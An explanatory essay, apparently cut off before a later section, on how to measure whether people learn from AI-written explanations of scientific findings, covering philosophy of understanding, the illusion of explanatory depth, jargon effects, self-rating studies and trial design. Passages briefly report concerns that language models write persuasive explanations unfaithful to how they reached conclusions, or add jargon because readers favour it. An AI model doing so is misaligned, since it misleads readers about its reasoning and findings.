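# Measuring whether people learn from AI explanations of scientific findings

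## What is the difference between having an AI's result and understanding it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems, predict protein structures and propose drugs and materials, and language models write explanations of these findings. Whether people learn from those explanations is an empirical question, but answering it requires saying what it means to learn a finding. Mathematics is the clearest example. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that such a check can establish that a proof is correct before anyone understands it, and that a mathematician who then reads it line by line may still not know why the theorem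 holds.

A result is whatever the AI system found, such as a theorem, a prediction, a design or an answer, with or without reasons. An explanation is material meant to show a person why the result holds or how the system reached it. Understanding is a person's ability to explain the finding, apply it to new cases and say what would change if the conditions changed, all without help. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine a computer discovering the best battery material yet known. The material would be a result, perhaps a revolutionary one, but they argue that chemists would understand it only once they could apply the principles behind it to other problems without running the computation again.

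A reader can come away from a true, complete and well-written explanation knowing only the result. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) compares successful explanation to installing software. One person can "install" an explanation in another who speaks the same language, and the installation has worked when the listener can predict phenomena they have never experienced. Prediction alone is probably too narrow a standard, since people can predict eclipses from a printed table without understanding them, but the evidence of understanding is still in what the listener can do afterwards.

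### Understanding as an ability

Many philosophers treat understanding as a set of abilities. Alison Hills calls the central one "cognitive control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) retells her example of a person who accepts on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. That person may have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand it, they must be able to use that connection to draw further inferences. Car mechanics have this kind of ability with engines. They can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

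Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, came to a similar view from the practice of physics. He and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and that a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a weight on a spring bobs up and down once in a time T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass of the weight and k is the stiffness of the spring. Anybody can put numbers into this formula, but a person who finds the theory intelligible can also say straight away that a stiffer spring will make the weight bob faster, and why.

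De Regt's later, stricter version requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Gonzalez Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2023), which de Regt co-wrote, starts from this version. The paper notes that seeing a theory's consequences without calculating is enough to show that the theory is intelligible to someone, but is not the only way to show it. This test suits mathematical theories best, so a cell biologist might have to show understanding differently.

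They also treat understanding as a matter of degree rather than yes or no, and propose to measure it with three kinds of questions. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron, and can be answered with a good memory or a search engine. Why-questions ask for an explanation, often a contrastive one, such as why this patient got better on the treatment and that one did not. What-if questions ask people to infer what would happen under different conditions, such as what happens to the bobbing weight if the spring is stiffer or breaks. Somebody who has memorised an AI's explanation can answer the what-questions and why-questions that the explanation anticipated. Questions about unexpected contrasts and changed conditions are much harder to answer from memory, so a test that relies on them is better at distinguishing understanding from recall.

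Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how* (2018), argues that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same kind of cognitive ability as ordinary knowledge of facts. Even knowing that a traffic light is red seems to require that you would have got the colour right if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa likewise calls the abilities "especially unspecial". The two sides disagree about what kind of state understanding is, but both grant that a person who understands can do these things, which is nearly all that measuring understanding requires.

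### Knowing, trusting and feeling enlightened

Knowledge is easier to gain than understanding. According to Duncan Pritchard, someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why the tides rise and fall, but a curious person would keep asking until they could see how the moon's pull produces them. The same is true when the source is an AI system of proven accuracy, because the reader has good reason to believe the result but understands little of it.

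Philosophers disagree over whether telling people something can give them understanding as well as knowledge. Myles Burnyeat held that expressing one's understanding does not normally impart it, whereas stating a fact does impart knowledge. Hills offers a reason: if understanding is a skill, words will transmit it about as badly as they transmit other skills. A possible counterexample is someone who arrives late to a meeting and says "traffic", which the person waiting understands at once. This does not refute Hills, because the one-word answer works only on a listener who already knows about roads and rush hours.

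This suggests that the same AI explanation could help a specialist understand a finding but leave a newcomer with only a bare fact, so anyone who calls an explanation good needs to say which readers it is good for.

Feeling enlightened is different from understanding. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern theory of scientific explanation, distrusted talk of understanding because a poor explanation can satisfy people completely, as conspiracy theories do. De Regt responded by separating the feeling from understanding as an ability, since a person can have either without the other.

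### Judging a machine by what people learn from it

If understanding is an ability of the person learning, we can grade an AI system by its effect on people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes such a scale, which the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak machine learner improves its predictions by learning from data. A strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong one teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform measurably better than they could by studying the data alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) specifies that people must improve on cases they did not learn from.

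AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences, would count as a weak learner on this scale despite its accuracy. As King describes it, the network learned an implicit mapping from sequence to structure, with no compact symbolic theory of folding that a biologist could read. A system that produced ten thousand correct rules would count as a strong learner even if the rules helped nobody. A programmer could confirm that it was a strong learner by looking at the output, but finding out whether the rules help people requires testing readers, some with the explanation and some with only the data.

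Krenn and colleagues ask when an AI has itself understood something. One of their answers is that it has if it can transfer its understanding to a human expert, and they argue that scientists recognise understanding in one another in the same way. In their test, a teacher, human or machine, explains a scientific theory and its qualitative consequences to a human student. A referee then examines the student and teacher separately. If the referee cannot tell the quality of their explanations apart, in various contexts and on non-trivial points, the teacher has understood the theory.

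Failing this test proves little because, as Gonzalez Barman and colleagues object, the student may simply be a bad learner. Krenn and colleagues also believe, but have not shown, that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it, even when it is far beyond present human knowledge. They set aside whether the machine's explanation is true. This is a serious gap for people who want to learn a finding, because a student who learned a false explanation well would still match the teacher.

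King's own proposal, from August 2026, still tests the student but doesn't compare the student with the teacher. King worked on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. He suggests that the strongest test would be whether scientists taught by the AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. This test would tend to expose a wrong explanation, because the scientists' answers can be checked by experiment or proof. It is also much harder to run, because the right answers may not yet be known for a real discovery and few people have the background to take the test.

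King compares scientists with their earlier selves, while Michie compares them with what people could manage from the data unaided. Improvement on King's comparison might come from practice rather than the explanation, but his criteria for judging AI scientists also include a controlled study of human performance, which would deal with this. He asks for faithfulness as well, because language models can write persuasive explanations that have little to do with how the system reached its conclusion. Such an explanation might still teach people something true, so an evaluator has to check separately whether people improved and whether the explanation was faithful.

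### What understanding adds

Much of the practical case for understanding a finding concerns what happens when the finding fails. King notes that a model may predict accurately because it has picked up a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of its training data. All three can look the same on test data that resemble the training data. Someone who understands the finding can say where it should fail and check there. Heidari and Mohseni argue more generally that a society needs some check on its AI systems that does not depend entirely on those systems, and that for now this requires human understanding.

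Understanding a result also lets people build on it. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for new quantum experiments that found a design with considerably more entanglement (the linkage between quantum particles) than anyone expected. The researchers worked out why, and this gave them a new way of generating entanglement that they could use in other designs without any computation.

Misuse is easier to overlook. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant by the theorem, or that an engineer who relies on the theorem has met its conditions. Catching either mistake requires someone who knows what the theorem is about.

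### When the result is enough

Many people would say that reliable results are what they want from science, and medicine has good examples. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. If an AI system found a cure, banning its use until somebody understood it would lead to deaths.

Heidari and Mohseni, who hold that human understanding is an essential aim of science, concede most of this. They would let doctors use an AI-found treatment that has passed its clinical trials, as long as the scientific record labels it as verified but not yet understood and researchers go on to look for the explanation. They admit that studying why a treatment works would take resources away from finding something new.

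A more philosophical version of the objection is that scientists have always relied on colleagues whose work they cannot follow. If established reliability is enough to justify that trust, as the philosopher Ortmann argues it is for AI, then a reliable machine raises no new problem. Heidari and Mohseni reply that with a human expert, somebody still understands the work and can answer questions and take responsibility. This seems right about the community but less persuasive about the individual. For a physician treating a patient much like the ones in the trials, it makes little difference whether nobody knows the mechanism or only she doesn't. But if the patient is unlike them, or takes a combination of drugs that no trial covered, somebody has to reason from the mechanism or run another trial.

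People can also understand a result in part. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s by having a computer check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether they had a proof or had only learned that the theorem was true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI's proof may have no strategy that anyone understands. Since nobody can study all such findings, Heidari and Mohseni would begin with those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse and those on which many other findings depend. It would then be a long time before anyone understood many of the correct results, but for most of them the delay would probably do little harm.

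## Why is a scientist's own sense of understanding unreliable?

People judge their own understanding badly, so asking scientists whether they understood an AI's explanation is an unreliable way to find out. Some of the things that mislead people, such as length and technical vocabulary, are common in text written by language models. Asking is still the easiest method, and it can be used even for a finding so new that nobody could write an exam about it.

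### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found, across several versions of an experiment, that people rated their understanding of everyday objects lower after writing an explanation of how the objects work than they had before. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the item works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

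Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta), probably because people rarely have to explain a mechanism. Someone who can't name a capital finds out as soon as they try, but most people use zippers all their lives without discovering that they can't explain how they work.

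Psychologists disagree about what the drop means. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works, for example, usually wants to know how to pair it with their phone, not how it uses radio waves. If so, people give the first rating honestly, but they are answering the easier question of how well they can operate the device. A chemist could similarly know what an AI model predicts and when to use it, and mistake that for understanding how it works.

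In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers (2023) found in three experiments that people who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about unrelated things. Explaining a zipper made them less sure that they knew how snow forms. If the drop came only from the gaps people noticed in their account of the zipper, their ratings for snow should not have changed. At least part of the drop seems to be a general loss of confidence. So the rating people give after explaining isn't accurate either, and someone has to examine the explanation itself to find out what they know.

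Researchers have found the illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports recent views that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps. He argues that science works anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. A scientist can therefore be very productive with a shallow grasp of much of what they use. But relying on others in this way also gives scientists plenty of practice at treating a colleague's understanding as if it were their own.

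Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues against the idea that scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding. He points out that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional know this. He recommends formal models and preregistration (publishing a plan for a study before running it) to expose illusions. These are good tools, partly because they force people to commit to definite claims. But a scientist can believe that all explanations are provisional and still not know which step of a particular explanation they have failed to follow.

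### Why bad explanations satisfy people

An explanation can feel satisfying for reasons unrelated to its quality. In the best-known demonstration, from 2008, Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* recounts that some explanations were good and some bad, and that half of each kind included information about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. The bad ones only restated the phenomenon. Novices found the bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but not the good ones. There were 81 novices, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Students taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience showed the same pattern.

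Expertise seems to help. In a follow-up study described in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, experts judged that irrelevant neuroscience made good explanations worse, while non-experts gave higher ratings to explanations that contained it. Scientists may therefore be better at judging explanations in their own speciality, but a biologist reading an AI's explanation of a statistical result is probably closer to a non-expert. A related but separate claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing, failed to replicate in several later studies, according to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*.

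*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) explains much of why this happens, using nine experiments with 6,698 people. One example is candy that sparks when crushed. A circular explanation said only that crushing the candy can produce light. Another version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, which explains nothing to a reader who has never heard of a lepton. Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by about 0.7 of a point. It made no detectable difference when the explanation was complete, tracing each step from crushed sugar through static electricity to visible light. Replacing plain words with jargon in a complete explanation made people less satisfied.

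Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers can tell when a plain circular explanation is missing something, but when it includes a technical term, they assume the term supplies the missing part. In one experiment, the researchers replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", and the invented terms still made circular explanations more satisfying.

Asking readers to write their own explanation removed much of the effect. After trying, people lowered their rating of how well they could explain a phenomenon by 0.42 of a point when they had read a circular explanation of it with jargon. The same people raised their rating by 0.17 of a point for a phenomenon they had read about in plain words. A general loss of confidence, of the kind Meyers found, can't account for the increase, so here people seem to have discovered something specific about what they had learned.

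The researchers had predicted that people who read jargon would overestimate how highly others would rate their explanations, but people underestimated this in every condition. However, readers who went on to drop the jargon from their own explanations couldn't predict, before writing, which of these explanations others would rate highly. Overconfidence was therefore less of a problem than misjudging which explanations were better.

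Jargon is one of several features that make explanations attractive. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier research showing that people also prefer explanations that are longer, name more causes, attach an empty label to the phenomenon, or give it a purpose even where none exists. A language model can easily supply all of these. Cruz and Lombrozo worry that models could come to use jargon by default because readers respond well to it, though they did not test any models.

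### How much information do self-ratings carry?

*Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) reports almost no relationship between self-ratings and test scores, although even a noisy measure of learning should show some. Adults read answers to scientific and other why-questions, rated how satisfying the answers were, and later took a short multiple-choice test. The standardised coefficient between satisfaction and test score, where 0 means no relationship, was −0.04 in one study and 0.06 in a repeat with 320 people. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Asking people directly how much they had learned worked no better, with a coefficient of −0.04.

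Satisfaction tracked the *feeling* of having learned something useful. Another experiment suggested that this feeling partly causes the satisfaction. Readers will therefore tend to like an explanation that seems to teach them something, whether or not it does.

Satisfaction was a slightly better guide to how faithfully participants could reproduce the explanation from memory, with a positive coefficient of 0.12. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, recall accounts for between one and two per cent of the variation in satisfaction ratings.

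The multiple-choice test had serious weaknesses. It had only four questions, people got about 60% of them right in the first of these studies, and nobody took a test beforehand, so the scores mixed what people learned with what they already knew. A better test might well find a stronger link. But Liquin and Lombrozo also cite research going back to the 1980s in which readers judged how well they had understood a passage and then answered questions about it. Those judgements, too, were often only weakly related to the scores or not related at all, so one poor test is unlikely to explain the whole result.

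Averaging a thousand scientists' ratings of an AI explanation should remove most of the random error, but not a bias that most of the scientists share. Jargon raised the average rating of circular explanations, so a larger panel would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated average. A developer who compared two explanations by asking readers which was more satisfying could reliably choose the worse one.

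However, some ways of asking people about their understanding are more reliable than others. When Cruz and Lombrozo replaced plain words with jargon in circular explanations, readers found the explanations more satisfying but less comprehensible. Asking readers whether they could follow a text is therefore less likely to mislead than asking whether it satisfied them. Asking after people have tried to explain the finding themselves also helps. In the same experiments, people's ratings of their own explanations agreed better with other people's ratings after such an attempt, except among those who had reproduced the jargon, for whom there was no clear change.

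### Longer AI explanations and misplaced confidence

These experiments used texts written by people, but Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested explanations written by language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 adults in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all now well behind newer models.

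The study tested whether readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score was the chance that they would give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which readers didn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

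In a second experiment, people saw a long explanation for some questions, a short one for others, and for the rest only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The longer the text, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But the long explanations did not make them better at spotting errors. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

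Matching the wording to the model's confidence, so that it expressed doubt when confidence was low, narrowed the gap. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect by selecting the responses in which the wording happened to match. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most people lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they accepted the model's answer in 82% of cases.

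This evidence comes from laypeople and concerns trust in an answer rather than understanding. Specialists would have their own knowledge to draw on. Today's models also make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so confidence in them is more often justified. But readers who trust longer answers more will be just as confident in the mistakes that remain.

### Messeri and Crockett's warning to scientists

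The most influential attempt to apply this psychology to research is *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. They read what scientists had written about their hopes for AI and identified four roles for it. As an Oracle, AI searches and summarises the literature and proposes hypotheses. As a Surrogate, it generates data in place of measurements or human participants. As a Quant, it analyses datasets too large or complex for people. As an Arbiter, it reviews papers and predicts which findings will replicate.

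In each role, AI is supposed to overcome some human limit, and Messeri and Crockett argue that this is why it is so easy to trust. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective, when they had a lot to do and when the work got harder. Research has all of these features. Once scientists treat an AI system as a knowledgeable colleague, they become prone to a mistake people make with human colleagues, confusing what someone else understands with what they understand themselves.

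Studies outside AI provide good evidence of this confusion. When people learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well, they reported understanding it better themselves, even though nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations also overestimate what they know without it. Messeri and Crockett cite a study in which students who answered test questions with an AI's help overestimated their own knowledge.

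They derive three illusions from this. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth again. For example, a scientist trains a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and comes to believe that they understand it, although the model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI system has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

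The second and third illusions concern whole fields more than single readers. They matter for learning from AI explanations because a reader might fully understand an explanation and still not notice which alternatives it left out. A test that covers only the finding would not reveal this.

Messeri and Crockett base their argument on a review of the literature. They did not test any scientists, and much of the research they draw on concerns laypeople or students. They don't say that scientists should avoid AI, and they think the risk may be low when scientists use it for work they could have done themselves. They leave open how expertise and training affect the risk.

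Research suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth also leads people to overestimate how well they understand AI systems. In a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, non-technical users saw explanations of a model's individual predictions, and felt less sure that they understood the model after the researchers tested them on it.

Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others but clustered around fewer topics. Messeri and Crockett predicted this narrowing. However, the illusion of exploratory breadth also requires that scientists fail to notice it, and paper counts don't measure what scientists believe about their field. Researchers who take up AI may also have differed from their colleagues to begin with.

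Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments are the closest evidence on the illusion of explanatory depth, but they tested laypeople reading a few sentences. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes information easier to get, which is plausible but untested. A test would require asking scientists to rate how well they understand an AI's finding, then comparing their ratings with their answers to questions about it.

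### What scientists report about their own use of AI

Large surveys of scientists who use AI now exist, but they do not necessarily measure understanding. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. News reports focused on the finding that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but that figure comes from a much smaller group. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 251 scientists took the survey and 250 answered this question, which asked them to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

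The same scientists estimated that their work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. They had all applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then chosen to answer a survey about AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most of their colleagues. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimate because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. About 45% of respondents also said the time they spent checking or correcting the AI's answers limited its value.

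A survey like this is good evidence of what scientists expect and how they feel about their tools. The message records add evidence of what they do, although software sorted the messages into categories. Reading and acquiring knowledge made up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, the largest share EconoTimes reports, so many of these scientists use ChatGPT to learn.

The records also show that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, on average, by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. It is hard to tell from this how critically they read, because a scientist might follow up after noticing a gap in the explanation or because they wanted a shorter paragraph. When they didn't follow up, they may have understood the answer, or they may have been under the illusion of explanatory depth and seen no reason to ask another question.

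Google's survey has similar limits. The more than 600 scientists who answered it reported saving nearly seven hours a week (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). In both companies' surveys, scientists said they felt much more productive, but they could be misjudging themselves in the same way in both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the reported hours are right, a scientist who saves them by reading summaries instead of papers may understand as much as before or much less, and would probably feel equally well informed either way.

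## What would a fair test of learning look like?

If self-ratings can't show whether an AI's explanation taught people anything, researchers have to test people's knowledge. But people can score well for many reasons besides a good explanation. They may have already known the subject, copied from the text, memorised its sentences, or improved by practising the questions. Physics teachers have dealt with these problems since the 1980s, and most of their solutions also work for AI explanations.

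### Building the test step by step

Suppose an AI system has found a rule for predicting which alloys crack in the cold and has written an explanation of why the rule holds. Researchers want to know whether engineers learn from the explanation.

The researchers first measure a baseline by asking every engineer questions about cracking before showing them anything from the AI. Without a baseline, a high score at the end might only mean that an engineer already knew a lot about alloys. The researchers then assign the engineers to groups at random, which makes the groups roughly alike in ways that the baseline misses, such as motivation. The engineers have to try on the baseline test. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, warns that students who don't will later seem to have learned more than they did. The baseline questions can also show engineers what to look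 for in the explanation. To measure this effect, the researchers could let a random part of each group skip the questions.

Next, every group studies for the same fixed time. Otherwise an explanation could produce better results just because people spent longer studying it. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), 30 undergraduates in science and engineering read about research topics in news stories, paper abstracts or posts on X. They learned much more from the news stories than from the posts, but they also spent more time on them, so some of the difference may be due to time. The engineers who get no explanation also need something useful to do, such as studying the rule itself or a set of alloys that did and didn't crack, because almost any text would look good compared with doing nothing.

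The researchers then take away the AI and the text, which rules out copying. Under the definition Ai and colleagues use, people study the material briefly and then answer "without further sight" of it. This is harder to enforce now that participants at home can ask another chatbot. For a finding that matters, the test probably has to take place in a supervised room.

To rule out memorising, the test has to include transfer tasks, which are new problems that someone can solve if they grasped the idea. Soós and colleagues used the same six questions before and after reading, so readers could remember a question and look out for its answer. Four questions had answers stated in the source, and two required an inference from it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure covers comprehension of a fixed set of questions, not scientific understanding in general.

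Ai and colleagues' trial has a better transfer test. Participants learned to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by connecting an extra power source at a chosen point and seeing whether a lightbulb came back on. The best first test splits the possible locations of the fault in half, because either result then rules out half of them. After the lessons, participants solved new circuit problems, then looked for a clog in a system of water pipes and for a number in an ordered list. Memorising where to connect the power source would not help them search the list, but a participant who had grasped the idea of halving would start in the middle. The scoring gave full marks for the most informative test available, none for a test that revealed nothing, and partial marks in between.

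A transfer task that is too close to the lesson rewards memory, while one that is too far from it mostly measures general ability, so it is easy to argue after a trial about whether the task was fair. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) suggests a way to settle this beforehand. It defines understanding relative to a scope, which is a set of questions with a probability attached to each, so that common, important or difficult questions can count for more. If researchers write down the scope before the trial and draw the test questions from it at random, nobody can later pick the questions on which the explanation happened to work.

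If the second test uses new questions, it may be easier than the first. The usual solution is to write two versions and give half of each group version A first and the other half version B first.

Finally, the researchers test people again after a delay of perhaps a few weeks. An engineer can remember the steps of an argument for ten minutes but be unable to use them a month later, and scientists mostly need learning they can still use later. But taking the first test is practice, so people who take both tests may remember more than they otherwise would. The researchers can avoid this by testing some of the engineers only after the delay.

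Even with these steps, people can improve because they have seen this sort of question before, and only the control group accounts for that. Its members take the same tests at the same times, so researchers can subtract their practice gains from everyone else's gains.

Groups can also differ in how hard they try. Hake notes that people may do better because they know they are getting a special treatment (the Hawthorne effect), and that a control group may work harder to beat its rivals (the John Henry effect). He checked for the Hawthorne effect by examining 12 courses in which the new teaching method had been routine for years, and found that they did about as well as the rest. The effect could be larger with AI explanations, which are new to many people. One safeguard is to give the control group an AI-written text of the same length that covers the background but leaves out the explanation,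 so that both groups believe an AI has taught them.

### Turning scores into gains

The simplest measure is the learning gain:

learning gain = post − pre

Here "pre" is the score before learning and "post" the score after it. The trouble is that someone who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while someone who starts at 20% can gain 80. Hake popularised a correction, the normalised gain, which divides the gain by the room for improvement that was left. With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1:

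normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

A class whose average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has made half of its possible gain, so its normalised gain is 0.50. Hake called a normalised gain from 0.3 to 0.7 medium.

Hake used this measure to compare 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The students had taken multiple-choice tests of basic ideas about force and motion, with wrong answers modelled on common misconceptions. The average normalised gain was 0.23 in the 14 courses that relied on lectures and 0.48 in the 48 courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback. Teachers volunteered most of the data and nobody assigned students to courses at random, so the survey is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Hake acknowledged that teachers with poor results were less likely to send them in, but comparisons within single institutions showed much the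 same difference. No course reached a gain of 0.7, although many physics teachers thought the questions were too easy to put on an exam.

Hake argued that normalising made classes with different starting points comparable. In his data, the normalised gain had almost no correlation with the baseline score (0.02), while the raw gain had a clear negative one (−0.49). But Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) found that the normalised gain favours groups that start with high scores. Their paper, *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, used data from 4,551 students in 89 physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics courses. The bias could arise because the same raw gain produces a larger normalised gain when the starting score is higher. If one class goes from 20% to 44% and another from 60% to 84%, both gain 24 points, but their normalised gains are 0.30 and 0.60.

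This matters for AI explanations because specialists start with higher scores than newcomers. A developer could report that an explanation works twice as well for specialists even though both groups learned the same number of answers. The formula gives more credit for the last few answers, which is fair only if they are harder to learn, and that depends on the test.

Researchers can also choose whether to calculate the normalised gain from the group's average scores, as Hake did, or to calculate it for each person and then average the results. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) notes that many do the latter. In ordinary classes the two results are usually within 5% of each other, but they can differ greatly in a small group of experts. Suppose that one of two readers goes from 40% to 70% and the other slips from 90% to 80%. Their average score rises from 65% to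 75%, a normalised gain of 0.29, which suggests that the explanation helped. Their individual gains are 0.50 and −1, which average −0.25 and suggest that it did harm.

Nissen and colleagues compare the normalised gain with Cohen's d, which divides the raw gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Cohen's d is the usual measure in psychology and most education research. It does not depend on how much room people had to improve, but it exaggerates effects in small samples and fits poorly when many people score near the top or bottom. The paper also cites an older, more basic warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Furby, who thought researchers asking about gains should usually ask a different question.

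In a randomised trial there is something else to ask. If the groups started out alike, researchers can compare their scores at the end and use the baseline only to make the comparison more precise. Ai and colleagues define the effect of a machine's explanation in this way:

E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h

E_ex is the mean score of people who studied the machine's explanation (τ_ex) minus the mean score of similar people who studied only the examples (τ_h). Both groups answer new, randomly chosen questions. If E_ex is above zero by more than chance would explain, the machine may qualify as ultra-strong in Michie's sense. If it is below zero, people would have been better off without the explanation.

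E_ex captures the effect of every difference between the two groups, so it is a reliable measure of the explanation's effect only if the groups otherwise match. In Ai and colleagues' trial, the people given explanations also saw highlights in the feedback on their practice answers, while the self-study group saw none. Any difference between these groups would therefore reflect the highlights as well as the text. A third group also saw highlights, but received short explanations written by experts. Such a group can also help show whether an idea is too hard to teach in the time allowed, which may be the case if people learn nothing from either the machine's explanation or the expert's.

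### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Three groups of engineers take the baseline test on cracking alloys, and each group averages 40%. One group then gets no material, another gets only the AI's rule, and the third gets the rule and the explanation.

| Group | Before | After | Learning gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 0.17 |
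| Result only | 40% | 58% | 18 points | 0.30 |
| Result and explanation | 40% | 64% | 24 points | 0.40 |

A developer who tested only the third group could truthfully report a gain of 24 points, or a normalised gain of 0.40, in the same range as most interactive courses in Hake's survey. But 10 of those points came from practice, since the group with no material gained them too. Another 8 came from knowing the rule, and only 6 came from the explanation.

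If the second group's material were solved examples, the 6-point difference would be E_ex. Comparing against the first group instead would give a difference of 14 points, more than half of which would have nothing to do with the explanation.

Six points may well be worth having, but they are hard to detect. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

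n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 6)² ≈ 175

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Comparing two groups takes about 350 people, and all three take 525. The required number grows with the square of the ratio, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

This gives teams with small budgets an unfortunate incentive to compare the explanation with no material at all. The difference there is 14 points, so the study needs only about 33 people per group. These teams can get a clear positive result that way, but they can't afford the study that would show what the explanation contributed. Ai and colleagues ended up with 40 people in the self-study group and 62 in the group with machine explanations. On the scale of this example, a simple comparison of groups that size would reliably detect a difference of about 11 points but would usually miss one of 6.

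An effect is much harder to detect in small groups of elite experts. With ten people in each group, the explanation would have to add more than 25 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A study that small can also exaggerate the effect it finds. The difference has to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is 6 points, any significant result in the right direction will be at least three times too large. The study of chess grandmasters in the next section had four participants.

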